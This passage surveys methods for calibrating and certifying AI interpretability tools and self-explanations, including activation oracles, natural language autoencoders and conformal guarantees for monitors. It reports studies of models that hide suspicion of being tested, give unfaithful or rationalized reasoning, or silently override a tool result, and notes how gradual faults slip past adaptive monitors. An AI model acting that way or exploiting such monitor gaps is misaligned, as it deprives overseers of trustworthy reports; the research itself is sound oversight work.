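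Scoring listed candidates separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods did on every oracle. When only the most confident half of these answers was accepted, the observed selective risk (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) was at most 10%.

The list also made the oracles more accurate, with 53% to 65% of answers correct, compared with 22% to 43% when they answered freely. At least 98% of the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. Instead, the oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Such generic words take up probability that could have gone to the secret word, and a list of candidates excludes them. In the same cases, scoring the candidates found the right word 32% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

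An oracle's written confidence was a poor guide to whether its answer was right, as is often the case with language models' ordinary answers. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", an oracle wrote 100% after both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

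Agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the 20 answers vary. At a low temperature the oracle repeats itself, so agreement is high even when the answer is wrong. For one oracle, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.75 reduced the calibration error from 0.61 to 0.04. Torrielli and colleagues chose the temperature at which average agreement matched accuracy on a few words with known answers, and found that five words were enough.

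### Why 6,000 answers are so few

With 300 errors among 3,000 accepted answers, the binomial upper bound on the selective risk would be about 11%. But that bound requires independent cases, and for a given method and oracle, all 300 answers about one secret word come from the same fine-tuned model. An auditor will use the oracle on a model with a new secret, so the independent cases are the 20 secrets. Even if an oracle identified all 20, the upper 95% limit for its error rate on new secrets would be about 14%, the same as for a filter that accepts only 20 cases. A 5% limit would again require at least 59 secrets and no errors.

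The words differed greatly in difficulty. When the Qwen3-8B oracle answered by agreement, it found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time, and its overall accuracy was 40%. The standard error of that accuracy would be 0.6 percentage points if the 6,000 answers were independent. It is about 4.6 points when calculated from the separate accuracies of the 20 words, the same as for roughly 110 independent answers.

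Torrielli and colleagues checked their comparisons by resampling whole words, and the main ones came out the same in at least 98% of resamples. We can therefore be fairly confident about which scores are better, but much less confident about the error rate, which a certificate depends on.

Corrections to the scores didn't always carry over to new words either. On Qwen3-8B, a standard correction fitted to a random half of the answers reduced the calibration error of agreement from 0.07 to 0.03 on the other half, which contained the same words. When the researchers fitted the correction on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.09. The second test is closer to the auditor's situation, but it used only one random split of the words, and on the Qwen3.6-27B oracle the correction carried over well.

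### An auditor without candidates or labels

The auditor needs a list of possible answers to score candidates, and labeled examples to tune the other scores. Someone looking for a hidden objective has neither, because the objective is unknown and there are no past examples of it. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the hardest case and the most important for auditing. They suggest using answer probability or agreement to decide which descriptions to check by hand first. Both scores had an AUROC of at least 0.66 on every oracle. But without labels, the auditor cannot work out how many errors a given threshold would let through, and so cannot certify the descriptions that pass it.

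An incomplete list can be worse than no list, because the candidates' probabilities add up to 100% even when the right answer is missing. If the auditor lists "debt", "income" and "experience" but the activations mainly encode religion, the method still returns one of the three, possibly with high confidence.

The researchers also used labels to choose the layer for three of the four oracles, picking the layer at which each oracle was most accurate. For one of these oracles, a layer halfway through the model gave an accuracy of only 6%. An auditor with no known secrets to test on might pick such a layer and have no way to notice.

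### Descriptions without a question

A question can mislead an oracle by suggesting an answer, as when asking whether religion mattered prompts the answer "religion". A natural language autoencoder avoids this problem because it describes an activation without being given a question. Anthropic's researchers introduced the method to audit the company's Claude models (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

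The autoencoder consists of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a text, and the second turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the text has to carry information about h. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

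This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To keep them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of ordinary texts. Further training made the descriptions more informative on tests with known answers, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

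They found three signs that a claim is more likely to be true:

- It concerns a general theme and not a specific name, quotation or other detail.
- It also appears in the descriptions of neighboring tokens.
- The reconstruction gets worse when the claim is deleted. This sign held on average but was noisy for individual texts.

A bank could combine these signs into a confidence score and calibrate it on claims about a letter's text, such as "the letter mentions a temple", because anyone can check them by reading the letter. The resulting guarantee would cover claims of that kind but not claims such as "the model regards the applicant as an outsider", which no one can check by reading the letter, because the two kinds are not exchangeable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their findings to claims about the text.

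### Rates of suspicion and single cases

The same lack of labels affects one of the method's main uses, finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in the model's responses, and flagged the transcript if any description indicated such a suspicion. Flags became more common when the researchers steered the model toward the idea of a test, and became less common or stayed at the same level when they made the test prompts more realistic.

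These results support comparisons between batches of transcripts. But the researchers warn that the flag rate is not calibrated, so a 20% rate does not mean that the model believed it was being tested 20% of the time. In one evaluation, the model openly mentioned the test in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because the 50 tokens often did not include the mention.

The background rate is uncertain too. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers then found that 10 of 16 evaluations had a rate above 5%. But with only 50 ordinary transcripts, the upper 95% limit for the background rate is about 12%, so a rate of 8% on an evaluation might not be unusual.

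An independent test is more useful for judging a single description than a rate measured across many descriptions. In one transcript, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of its internals suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported this account.

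Researchers can also test a description by editing it. They change some of its words, turn both versions back into activations, and steer the model with the difference. If the model's output changes to match the edit, the description captured something the output depended on. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme on "rabbit", and the researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. A failed edit is therefore only weak evidence against a description, though a successful one is good evidence for it.

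### Use in monitoring

Reading activations has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

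The bank could certify a limit on a monitor's false-alarm rate without certifying the monitor's descriptions. It would count how many harmless tasks set off an alarm, as it would for a probe. The limit would hold even if the descriptions contained invented details, as long as those details were equally common in calibration and in use. But someone reading the description behind a particular alarm would have no assurance that its details are right.

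### Labels for a component

An oracle or an autoencoder describes the activations from one text, whereas a neuron label describes what one component of a model responds to across many inputs. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that is labeled "lung opacity" but actually responds to the markings of a particular hospital.

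To label a neuron, researchers run the model on a collection of images and choose, from a list, the concept that best matches the neuron's activity. One measure of the match is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron is active and the concept is present, or neither is the case. Yan and colleagues prove that for a list of C concepts and n independent images, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured accuracy is within

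√(log(2C/δ) / (2n))

of its true accuracy. For 1,198 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this margin is 2.3 percentage points. The chosen label can then be at most 4.6 points less accurate than the best one on the list.

They also build a concept prediction set, which shows how much the label depends on the choice of images:

1. Draw a new collection of the same size from the original images, with replacement, and find the best label for it.
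2. Repeat this 100 times.
3. Add labels to the set, starting with the most common, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

In tests on image classifiers, the results depended on both the labeling method and the network. On ResNet-50, the NetDissect method returned its most common label in 79% of runs on average, and about two labels covered 90% of runs. On ConvNeXt-Base, the most common label appeared in only 28% of runs, and it took about seven labels to cover 90%.

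### What the coverage theorem assumes

Yan and colleagues also give a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. They assume that the right concept is on the list and that it matches the neuron better than any other concept by at least some gap Δ. From Δ and the number of images, they derive a limit p on the chance that one collection of images gives the wrong label. If the labels in the set account for k of K runs, the theorem states that

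P(the set contains the right concept) ≥ Σ C(K, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(K−i), summed from i = 0 to K − k − 1

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs are wrong. With K = 100 and k = 95, this is the chance of at most four wrong runs, which is 99.7% if p is 1% and 44% if p is 5%.

The formula treats the runs as independent, but they all use the same original images. If lung opacity and the hospital's markings happened to appear together in those images, almost every run could return the same wrong label, and more runs would not reveal the problem.

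The limit given by the formula also moves in the wrong direction. It falls as the set accounts for more runs and reaches zero when the set accounts for all of them, even though adding labels to a set cannot make it less likely to contain the right one. The experiments do not resolve these doubts, because they measured how much the labels varied, not how often the sets contained the right concept.

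The gap Δ can be tiny for rare concepts. In one of the paper's simulations, a neuron is active on 5% of images and a concept appears in 0.1% of them. The neuron responds to 90% of the images with the concept, so the label seems good, and its accuracy is 95.08%. An equally rare concept unrelated to the neuron would have an accuracy of 94.91%. To keep p at 1% with this gap, the margin formula requires more than 8 million images, compared with about 10,000 for a gap of 5 points. Recall, the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron, separates the two concepts much better, but only the one image in 1,000 that contains the concept counts toward the sample.

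Even the right label for a component can be wrong about a single input. In the same simulation, only 1.8% of the images that activate the neuron contain the concept. In another, with a more common concept, 60% do. If that second label were guaranteed to be right, there would still be a 40% chance that an image activating the neuron, picked at random by an auditor, lacks the concept.

Like a probe readout, a label doesn't show that the model uses what the label describes. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Some internal features were much more active for one name than for the rest, but the model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts when 15 of these features were switched off together. The features most selective for a name tended to have less effect on the output.

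### Measuring effects while testing continues

To find out whether a component matters, researchers switch it off or change it and rerun the model on many inputs. They often keep testing until the result looks clear, without fixing the number of inputs in advance. This invalidates an ordinary 95% confidence interval. If an auditor recalculates the interval after each of 20 equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses the true effect is about 25%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses intervals that stay valid while testing continues.

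A simple way to build such intervals is to divide the allowed failure probability δ among all possible stopping points, for example by allowing δ/(n(n + 1)) after the nth input. The total never exceeds δ, however long the test lasts, but the intervals are wider. Suppose the auditor switches off a "religion" feature and measures the share of refusals that turn into approvals. After 100 applications, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 14 percentage points if the auditor calculates the interval only once, and 25 points if it has to hold at every stopping point.

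If the feature reverses 30 of the 100 refusals, the wider interval runs from 5% to 55%. This interval describes the feature's effect over many applications, so it doesn't show whether the baker's refusal is one of those the feature reverses. The same kind of interval can cover a single case if the model's answers vary from run to run. The auditor would run the model on the baker's letter repeatedly, with and without the feature, and stop once the interval for the difference was narrow enough. That interval would bound how much the feature changes her own chance of refusal.

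## Calibration experiments with models' explanations of themselves

To filter self-explanations, the bank again needs a confidence score that is usually higher for faithful ones. Researchers have tried basing this score on other models' judgments, probes on activations, and the model's own stated confidence. How well each method works depends heavily on what the researchers counted as faithful.

### Separating faithful reasoning from unfaithful reasoning

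Human labels are the most direct standard. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected expert labels for more than 1,000 pieces of written reasoning from four language models in *FaithCoT-Bench*. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used 1,303 of these pieces, about 26% of them labeled unfaithful, to compare possible signals of unfaithfulness in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. The best signal was a score from 0 to 100 given by another language model that read the question and the reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.78.

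Whether the answer was wrong predicted unfaithful reasoning with an AUROC of 0.70, because 69% of the unfaithful reasoning led to wrong answers. None of the purpose-built measures did better. One of them, which deletes steps from the reasoning and checks how much the answer depends on them, had an AUROC of 0.35, well below chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can find the answer again without a missing step, while an answer supported by a rationalization depends on every step.

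The language-model judge had an AUROC of 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. If the scores of faithful and unfaithful reasoning follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with the judge's overall AUROC would have to withhold about half of all reasoning to bring the unfaithful share down to 10%. With the lower AUROC for wrong answers, where 45% of the reasoning was unfaithful, it would have to withhold more than 99%. The judge may be less accurate than these figures suggest, because it and the experts both worked from the written reasoning, and their agreement may partly reflect what a rationalization looks like rather than whether the reasoning was faithful.

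A label based on behavior avoids this problem. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model chose the hinted option only when it saw the hint, they labeled the answer as changed by the hint. They kept only cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so the text offered few clues. A probe on the activations at the end of the reasoning detected the changed answers better than a language model that read the whole text. A probe on the activations before the reasoning began did about as well as the language model.

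Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, labeled explanations using the model's internals instead. To name the country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer "Sweden". If its explanation names Bergman, the method checks whether "Bergman" can be decoded from the activations at the relevant point. For the largest model tested, the method could decode the person or thing named in 69% of explanations of correct answers and 60% of explanations of wrong ones. The researchers then trained a probe to detect the explanations that failed this check. But decoding "Bergman" shows only that the model represented him, and the model could have reached "Sweden" by a shortcut.

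### Predicting how the model will answer a similar case

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured simulatability, the gain in an observer's accuracy from seeing the explanation, on similar inputs instead of the original one. Their test has four steps:

1. Give the model a case, such as a patient's profile, and record its yes-or-no answer and its explanation.
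2. Find a real case in the same dataset that differs in one or two features.
3. Ask a second model to predict how the first will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Run the first model on the new case and check both predictions.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models made the predictions, four of which were also among the 18. To compare models fairly, they divided the gain by the room for improvement:

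normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 6/20, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was lowest on moral dilemmas (6%) and highest on diabetes (43%).

Mayne and colleagues classed 5% to 15% of each model's explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the model's behavior wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

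Most of the gain seems to come from reasoning sensibly about the case, as many models do, rather than from self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the replacements delivered 88% to 95% of the normalized gain, depending on the model family. The remaining 2 to 4 percentage points were statistically significant in all five families.

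As with any simulatability test, the size of the gain also depends on the observer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test on general-knowledge questions, in which explanations helped both people and language models. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker observer model and 15 for a stronger one. The gain also changed with the wording of the follow-up questions. A bank that used such a test to label explanations would have to fix the observer and the follow-up questions before calibrating.

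### Confidence as a filter

Mayne and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence as high, medium or low. The table combines all 18 models:

| Stated confidence | Share of predictions | Gain from the explanation | Observer correct with explanation | Model's own answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 11.9 points | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Medium | 58% | 10.2 points | 78.8% | 58.1% |
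| Low | 2% | 4.5 points | 63.9% | 67.8% |

Explanations were more helpful when confidence was higher, but answers were not more accurate. This pattern held for all the proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. Smaller open models were inconsistent. The gain was larger at high confidence for Gemma 3 27B, but smaller for Qwen3-8B.

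This is the most encouraging result so far for a filter, but a filter has to lower the error rate, which a larger gain does not guarantee. Keeping only the high-confidence explanations would accept 40% of cases and reduce the observers' error rate from 21.3% to 20.6%. A filter for a single proprietary model might do better, but the bank would still have little choice of threshold because there are only three confidence levels and one is rarely used.

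In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined the activations of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, a linear probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. Another probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

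The mismatch was worse when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The direction that separated high from low confidence and the one that separated high from low accuracy then pointed in opposing ways, with a similarity as low as −0.63. When the model only rated its confidence, the similarity rose to 0.26. A bank using stated confidence should therefore test whether asking for it separately gives a better score. Miao and Ungar got better-calibrated statements by reading the model's internal estimate and steering the stated confidence to match it.

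### When irrelevant wording changes the report

A model's report can also change in response to things that should make no difference. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four frontier models an impossible task, in which a system rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, the model had to rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One available tool was described as resetting the model's "internal processing state", but it only returned a message.

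After the models used the reset tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs succeeded at the task. A neutral tool that reported the system's status had a smaller effect in every model. The reset tool's description was enough to produce the drop, even with a neutral message. In two of the four models, an explicit instruction to ignore such language did not prevent the drop.

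The models chose when to use the reset tool, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The comparison with the neutral tool does not fully rule this out, because the reset tool's description recommended using it at such moments. Szeider also points out that the ratings could be faithful reports of an internal state that the wording changed. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to progress on the task.

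These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, who tested explanations of a decision by checking further decisions. Szeider tested ratings of a state that cannot be checked externally, and Miao and Ungar compared confidence with correctness in much smaller models. A model could describe quite well how it weighs debt and income and still base its rating of its own strain on a tool's description. The reason in the baker's file is closer to the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested, but their datasets consisted mostly of short profiles with a few standard features, whereas her letter is free text.

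### Certifying correct steps

Guarantees do exist for a different property of written reasoning. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, developed a method called CROP that keeps the beginning of a chain of reasoning and cuts it off before it is likely to go wrong:

1. Collect calibration examples in which people or programs have marked each step as right or wrong.
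2. Use a fixed scoring program to give every step a risk score.
3. For each candidate threshold, keep the steps before the first one whose score exceeds it, and count the examples in which the kept part contains an error.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (1 + number of such examples) / (n + 1) is at most the target α.
5. Apply this threshold to new reasoning.

With 99 examples and a target of 5%, the kept part may contain an error in at most 4 examples. Raising the threshold can only add steps to the kept part, so the number of examples with an error there never falls, and conformal risk control applies. If the examples and the new case are exchangeable, the kept part of the new reasoning has at most a 5% chance of containing a marked error.

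In one example, a model was asked to calculate what percentage of a card collection was water cards after some losses and purchases. It correctly found that 32 water cards remained, but did not subtract the lost cards from the total. The step with this error had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the two correct steps before it. A second model continued from there and got the right answer.

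With a 5% target, CROP kept 97% of the steps on an arithmetic dataset and 82% on school math problems. A conformal method that accepted or rejected the reasoning as a whole kept 96% and 78%. When another model was given the kept steps to repair, its final accuracy was higher than with the best alternative in five of eight comparisons.

The 5% is an average over all reasoning, including reasoning with no errors. If one example in five contains an error, the guarantee would allow the error to survive in a quarter of those flawed examples. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026) offers a related guarantee that, with a chosen confidence, a set of sampled responses contains a correct answer backed by valid reasoning at the target rate.

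Neither guarantee concerns faithfulness, as Cheung and colleagues state for CROP. Suppose the bank's model writes that the baker's debt payments are 43% of her income, that the limit is 40%, and that she is therefore over it. Every step is correct, even if the temple led to the refusal. Conversely, if the model misread the figure as 63% and refused her for that reason, CROP would aim to remove the step that explains the refusal.

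Of the 1,303 pieces of reasoning labeled in *FaithCoT-Bench*, 281 were faithful but led to a wrong answer, and 107 were unfaithful but led to a correct one. A perfect filter for correct answers would accept 789 pieces, of which 13.6% would be unfaithful, and would discard 29% of all the faithful reasoning.

### The nearest existing guarantee

No published study appears to attach a finite-sample guarantee to the faithfulness of self-explanations. The closest is *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Li and Huai, 2025), which asked models to answer medical questions and score how important each word of the question was to the answer. It then used conformal risk control to set the minimum score for including a word in the explanation, so that the expected share of important words left out stayed below a target.

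Human annotators had marked which words were essential, so the guarantee covers agreement with people, not faithfulness to the model. Li and Huai also set loose targets, testing limits of 45% and 80% on the share of marked words missed. At the 45% limit, explanations averaged about three words on one dataset, and the model missed 44% of the marked words on the other.

### A design for certifying self-explanations

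The parts of a certificate for faithfulness already exist. Suppose the bank wants to release explanations of refusals with a selective risk of at most 10%, at 95% confidence. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Label by behavior.** For each refusal, prepare five altered letters according to fixed rules. One corrects the stated reason, for example by lowering debt payments from 43% of income to 25%. The other four each change something that the explanation does not mention, such as the temple. The explanation counts as unfaithful if the refusal survives the correction or if any of the other changes reverses it.
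2. **Use independent cases.** Draw refusals at random from those the certificate is meant to cover, with one refusal per applicant.
3. **Fix one threshold.** Choose a confidence score and a threshold using other labeled refusals. To leave room for bad luck, aim for an unfaithful share of 5% among accepted explanations.
4. **Bound the error.** Score new refusals until the filter has accepted 200, and label those 200. If at most 12 are unfaithful, the exact binomial bound certifies the 10% limit.

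The labels need repeated runs because the model's answers vary. If it refuses a letter 90% of the time, a single run gives the other answer 10% of the time, but the majority of nine runs does so less than 0.1% of the time. Running the original and each altered letter nine times takes 54 runs per explanation, or 10,800 for all 200 explanations. The rules are strict, since an explanation would fail the first test if the applicant had two sufficient grounds for refusal and the model named only one.

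The better the filter ranks refusals, the fewer the bank has to score. If 26% of explanations are unfaithful, as in *FaithCoT-Bench*, a filter with an AUROC of 0.78 could accept only about 19% of explanations while keeping the unfaithful share of those accepted to 5%, again assuming bell curves of equal width. The bank would then need about 1,050 refusals to find 200 that pass. With an AUROC of 0.90, it would need about 360. If 5% of accepted explanations are in fact unfaithful, the bank has about an 80% chance of getting the certificate.

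Certification requires more calibration cases when the threshold is also chosen using the calibration data. Balaji (2026) studied filters for correct mathematical reasoning in *Certified by Abstention*, with calibration sets of 67 to 158 problems. With 20 candidate thresholds, a target error rate of 10% and 90% confidence, a certificate requires at least 51 accepted cases if none are wrong, or about 195 if 5% are wrong. When the target was three-quarters of a model's ordinary error rate, most combinations of model and score produced a certificate in no more than 10% of random calibration sets.

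To address this, Balaji used fixed-sequence testing that starts at a threshold expected to accept enough cases to pass. This raised the average share of calibration sets that produced a certificate from 10% to 28%, and the average acceptance rate from 5% to 16%, counting sets without a certificate as 0%.

A certificate deserves more suspicion when the procedure rarely issues one. The 95% confidence covers all calibration sets, including those that produce no certificate. If the true unfaithful share were 12%, the bank's procedure would issue a certificate less than 1% of the time, well within the 5% allowed, but every certificate it issued would be false. In one of Balaji's simulations, a method issued certificates for only 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of them were wrong. Most of the failures were small, with the true error rate typically 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms.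 An auditor should ask how many times the bank tried to get its certificate and how likely it was to succeed.

The certificate would state that at most 10% of the accepted explanations fail these particular tests. An auditor who can still run the model would do better to use the 54 runs on the baker's own letter. The filter is useful when nobody has time to test a refusal this way, or when the bank has already replaced the model that made it.

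## Tests of guarantees after the data change

A certificate is reliable only to the extent that the calibration cases match the cases in use. Researchers test how much a mismatch matters by choosing a threshold in one setting and measuring the error rate in another.

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in AI systems' answers to scientific questions. They used a small language model to score how likely each cited passage was to support its sentence, and flagged low-scoring citations for review. The score doesn't measure whether the system relied on the passage.

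The threshold was calibrated on 1,375 answers about research papers, paired with unrelated passages from the same papers. Flagging every score up to 0.42 caught the intended 90% of these mismatches. But it caught only 37% of 71 harder cases, in which the passage was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. Scores averaged 0.20 for the mismatches and 0.50 for the contradictions. Raising the threshold to catch 98% of the mismatches still caught only 61% of the contradictions.

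Recalibrating on the hard cases raised the threshold to 0.83 and restored the 90% rate. The system would then send about 46% of all citations to a reviewer, compared with 3% to 6% before. Goo and colleagues consider contradictions close to the worst case, so the old threshold would probably catch more than 37% of the mistakes these systems make in practice. A bank that calibrated its filter on planted unfaithful explanations could have the same problem if the planted ones were easier to spot than real ones.

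One recommendation is to label at least 200 flagged citations from any new system and recalibrate on them. But flagged citations exclude the mistakes that the old threshold missed, so the new threshold would probably be too low as well. A random sample avoids this but requires more labeling. The figure of 200 comes from a test that counted only unsupported citations, and if 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 of them means labeling about 4,000 citations.

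### Coverage over five months

Data can also drift gradually while a system is in use. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on January messages from Telegram channels about war to predict which messages would be widely forwarded. They calibrated it on messages from the same month, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell from 88.6% in January to 81.1% five months later, and accuracy fell from 70% to 59%.

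A simpler classifier's coverage fell similarly, from 93% in January to 82% in May, and its share of confident wrong answers rose from 2% to 9%. On Reddit posts about climate, the same kind of classifier's coverage took four years to fall from 94% to 85%. A fixed expiry date for certificates would therefore be too late for some data and needlessly early for other data. These figures are for predictions, so they do not show how quickly a certificate for explanations would go out of date.

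### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the bank knows how its applications have changed, it may be able to correct the calibration without new labels. Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to do this for conformal prediction in 2019. Their method assumes that only the mix of applications has changed, and that explanations of any given kind of application are as likely to be faithful as before.

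Suppose the bank's filter accepted 400 calibration explanations, most of them for short application forms, and that half of the accepted explanations are now for long letters:

| Kind of application | Calibration explanations | Unfaithful | Old share | New share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short form | 320 | 16 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Long letter | 80 | 20 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

The weight is the new share divided by the old share. Without weights, the selective risk is 36/400, or 9%, which seems to meet a 10% target. With weights, it is (0.625 × 16 + 2.5 × 20)/400, or 15%.

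Conformal prediction uses the weights in a similar way. It adds up the weights of the calibration cases, from the smallest score to the largest, and takes the score at which the sum first reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. With 99 calibration cases and equal weights, this is the 90th smallest score, as before.

Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 256 for the 400 explanations in the table. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of application missing from the calibration set, because there are no cases to give more weight to.

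For free text, the bank would have to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its output into weights. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four models that label prompts as harmful or harmless. For three of them, the classifier separated old from new inputs perfectly and gave every calibration case the lowest weight allowed. Since all the weights were equal, reweighting had almost no effect. The failure didn't show in the effective sample size, which equal weights put at its maximum of 300.

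Compressing each model's activations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised coverage on a collection of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety rules. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for one model and from 69% to 89.5% for another, close to the 90% target. But the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the theorem, which assumes that only the inputs change, did not apply. Leong also did not measure the size of the sets, so coverage may have risen because more of them contained both labels.

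### A bound that needs no weights

Without weights, the bank can still limit how much harm a shift can do if it knows the size of the shift. The total variation distance between two distributions, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. A false alarm is one such event, so if ε is the distance between the old and new harmless cases,

false-alarm rate after the shift ≤ α + ε

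*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound for phishing-email filters. By the same reasoning, a shift of size ε lowers coverage by at most ε.

Suppose the bank introduces a new type of loan, and 3% of its harmless refusals are now for that type. A probe with a 5% false-alarm limit would then have a false-alarm rate of at most 8%, even if it flagged every harmless refusal of the new type.

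Bista and colleagues also calibrated filters on legitimate emails from one archive and tested them on another. The target false-alarm rate was 1%. The actual rate reached 2.1% for one filter and 1.7% for another, but stayed below 1% in three other tests.

The bound is useless for large shifts. If a classifier can tell old cases from new ones with 90% accuracy when both are equally common, ε is at least 0.8. In Bista and colleagues' email collection, a simple classifier identified an email's source with 97.7% accuracy, so the bound probably allowed a false-alarm rate near 100%. The measured rate was about 2% at worst.

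An alarm depends only on the monitor's score, so the bank can get a smaller ε by comparing the distributions of scores instead of whole texts. But it has to compare the scores of harmless cases specifically, and it needs labels to identify them.

### Thresholds that adapt

A system can also adjust its threshold after every case. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes the sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. It requires the right answer for each case, which for explanations would mean running a faithfulness test on every one.

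Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, studied a version for monitors that requires no labels. The threshold q changes after each case by

q_new = q_old + η(e − α)

where e is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 if it did not, and η sets the speed of adaptation. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet case lowers it by 0.005, so one alarm cancels out nine quiet cases. Adding up the changes over T cases gives

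number of alarms − αT = (final threshold − initial threshold) / η

If the threshold ends within 1 of its starting value, the alarm rate over 1,000 cases is within 2 percentage points of 10%. This holds for any sequence of scores, exchangeable or not.

But the equation counts all alarms, including correct ones. If every refusal became harmful, the threshold would rise until the monitor flagged about 10% of them. The guarantee therefore controls how many cases people review but does not limit how many harmful cases the monitor misses.

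A slow fault can go unnoticed for the same reason. If scores rise by c per case, the alarm rate settles at α + c/η, no matter how far the scores have risen. In Atarmla's simulations, where ordinary scores had a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 0.0005 per case gave an alarm rate of 11%. After 16,000 cases at that speed, scores would be 8 standard deviations higher, but the alarm rate would still be 11%.

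A sudden fault is easier to notice than a gradual one, but only for a while. A jump of 4 standard deviations produces about 80 extra alarms in total, and then the alarm rate returns to 10%. In one simulation, such a jump briefly raised the rate to 26%, while a gradual fault that grew to twice that size never raised it above 14%.

A detector can catch slower faults if it uses a more accurate estimate of how much the alarm rate normally varies. Because each alarm makes the next one less likely, the rate over 800 cases normally varies by only about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points if alarms were independent. In 40 simulated runs where a fault raised the alarm rate by 1.2 points, a detector based on the smaller figure caught the fault every time, while one based on the larger figure never did.

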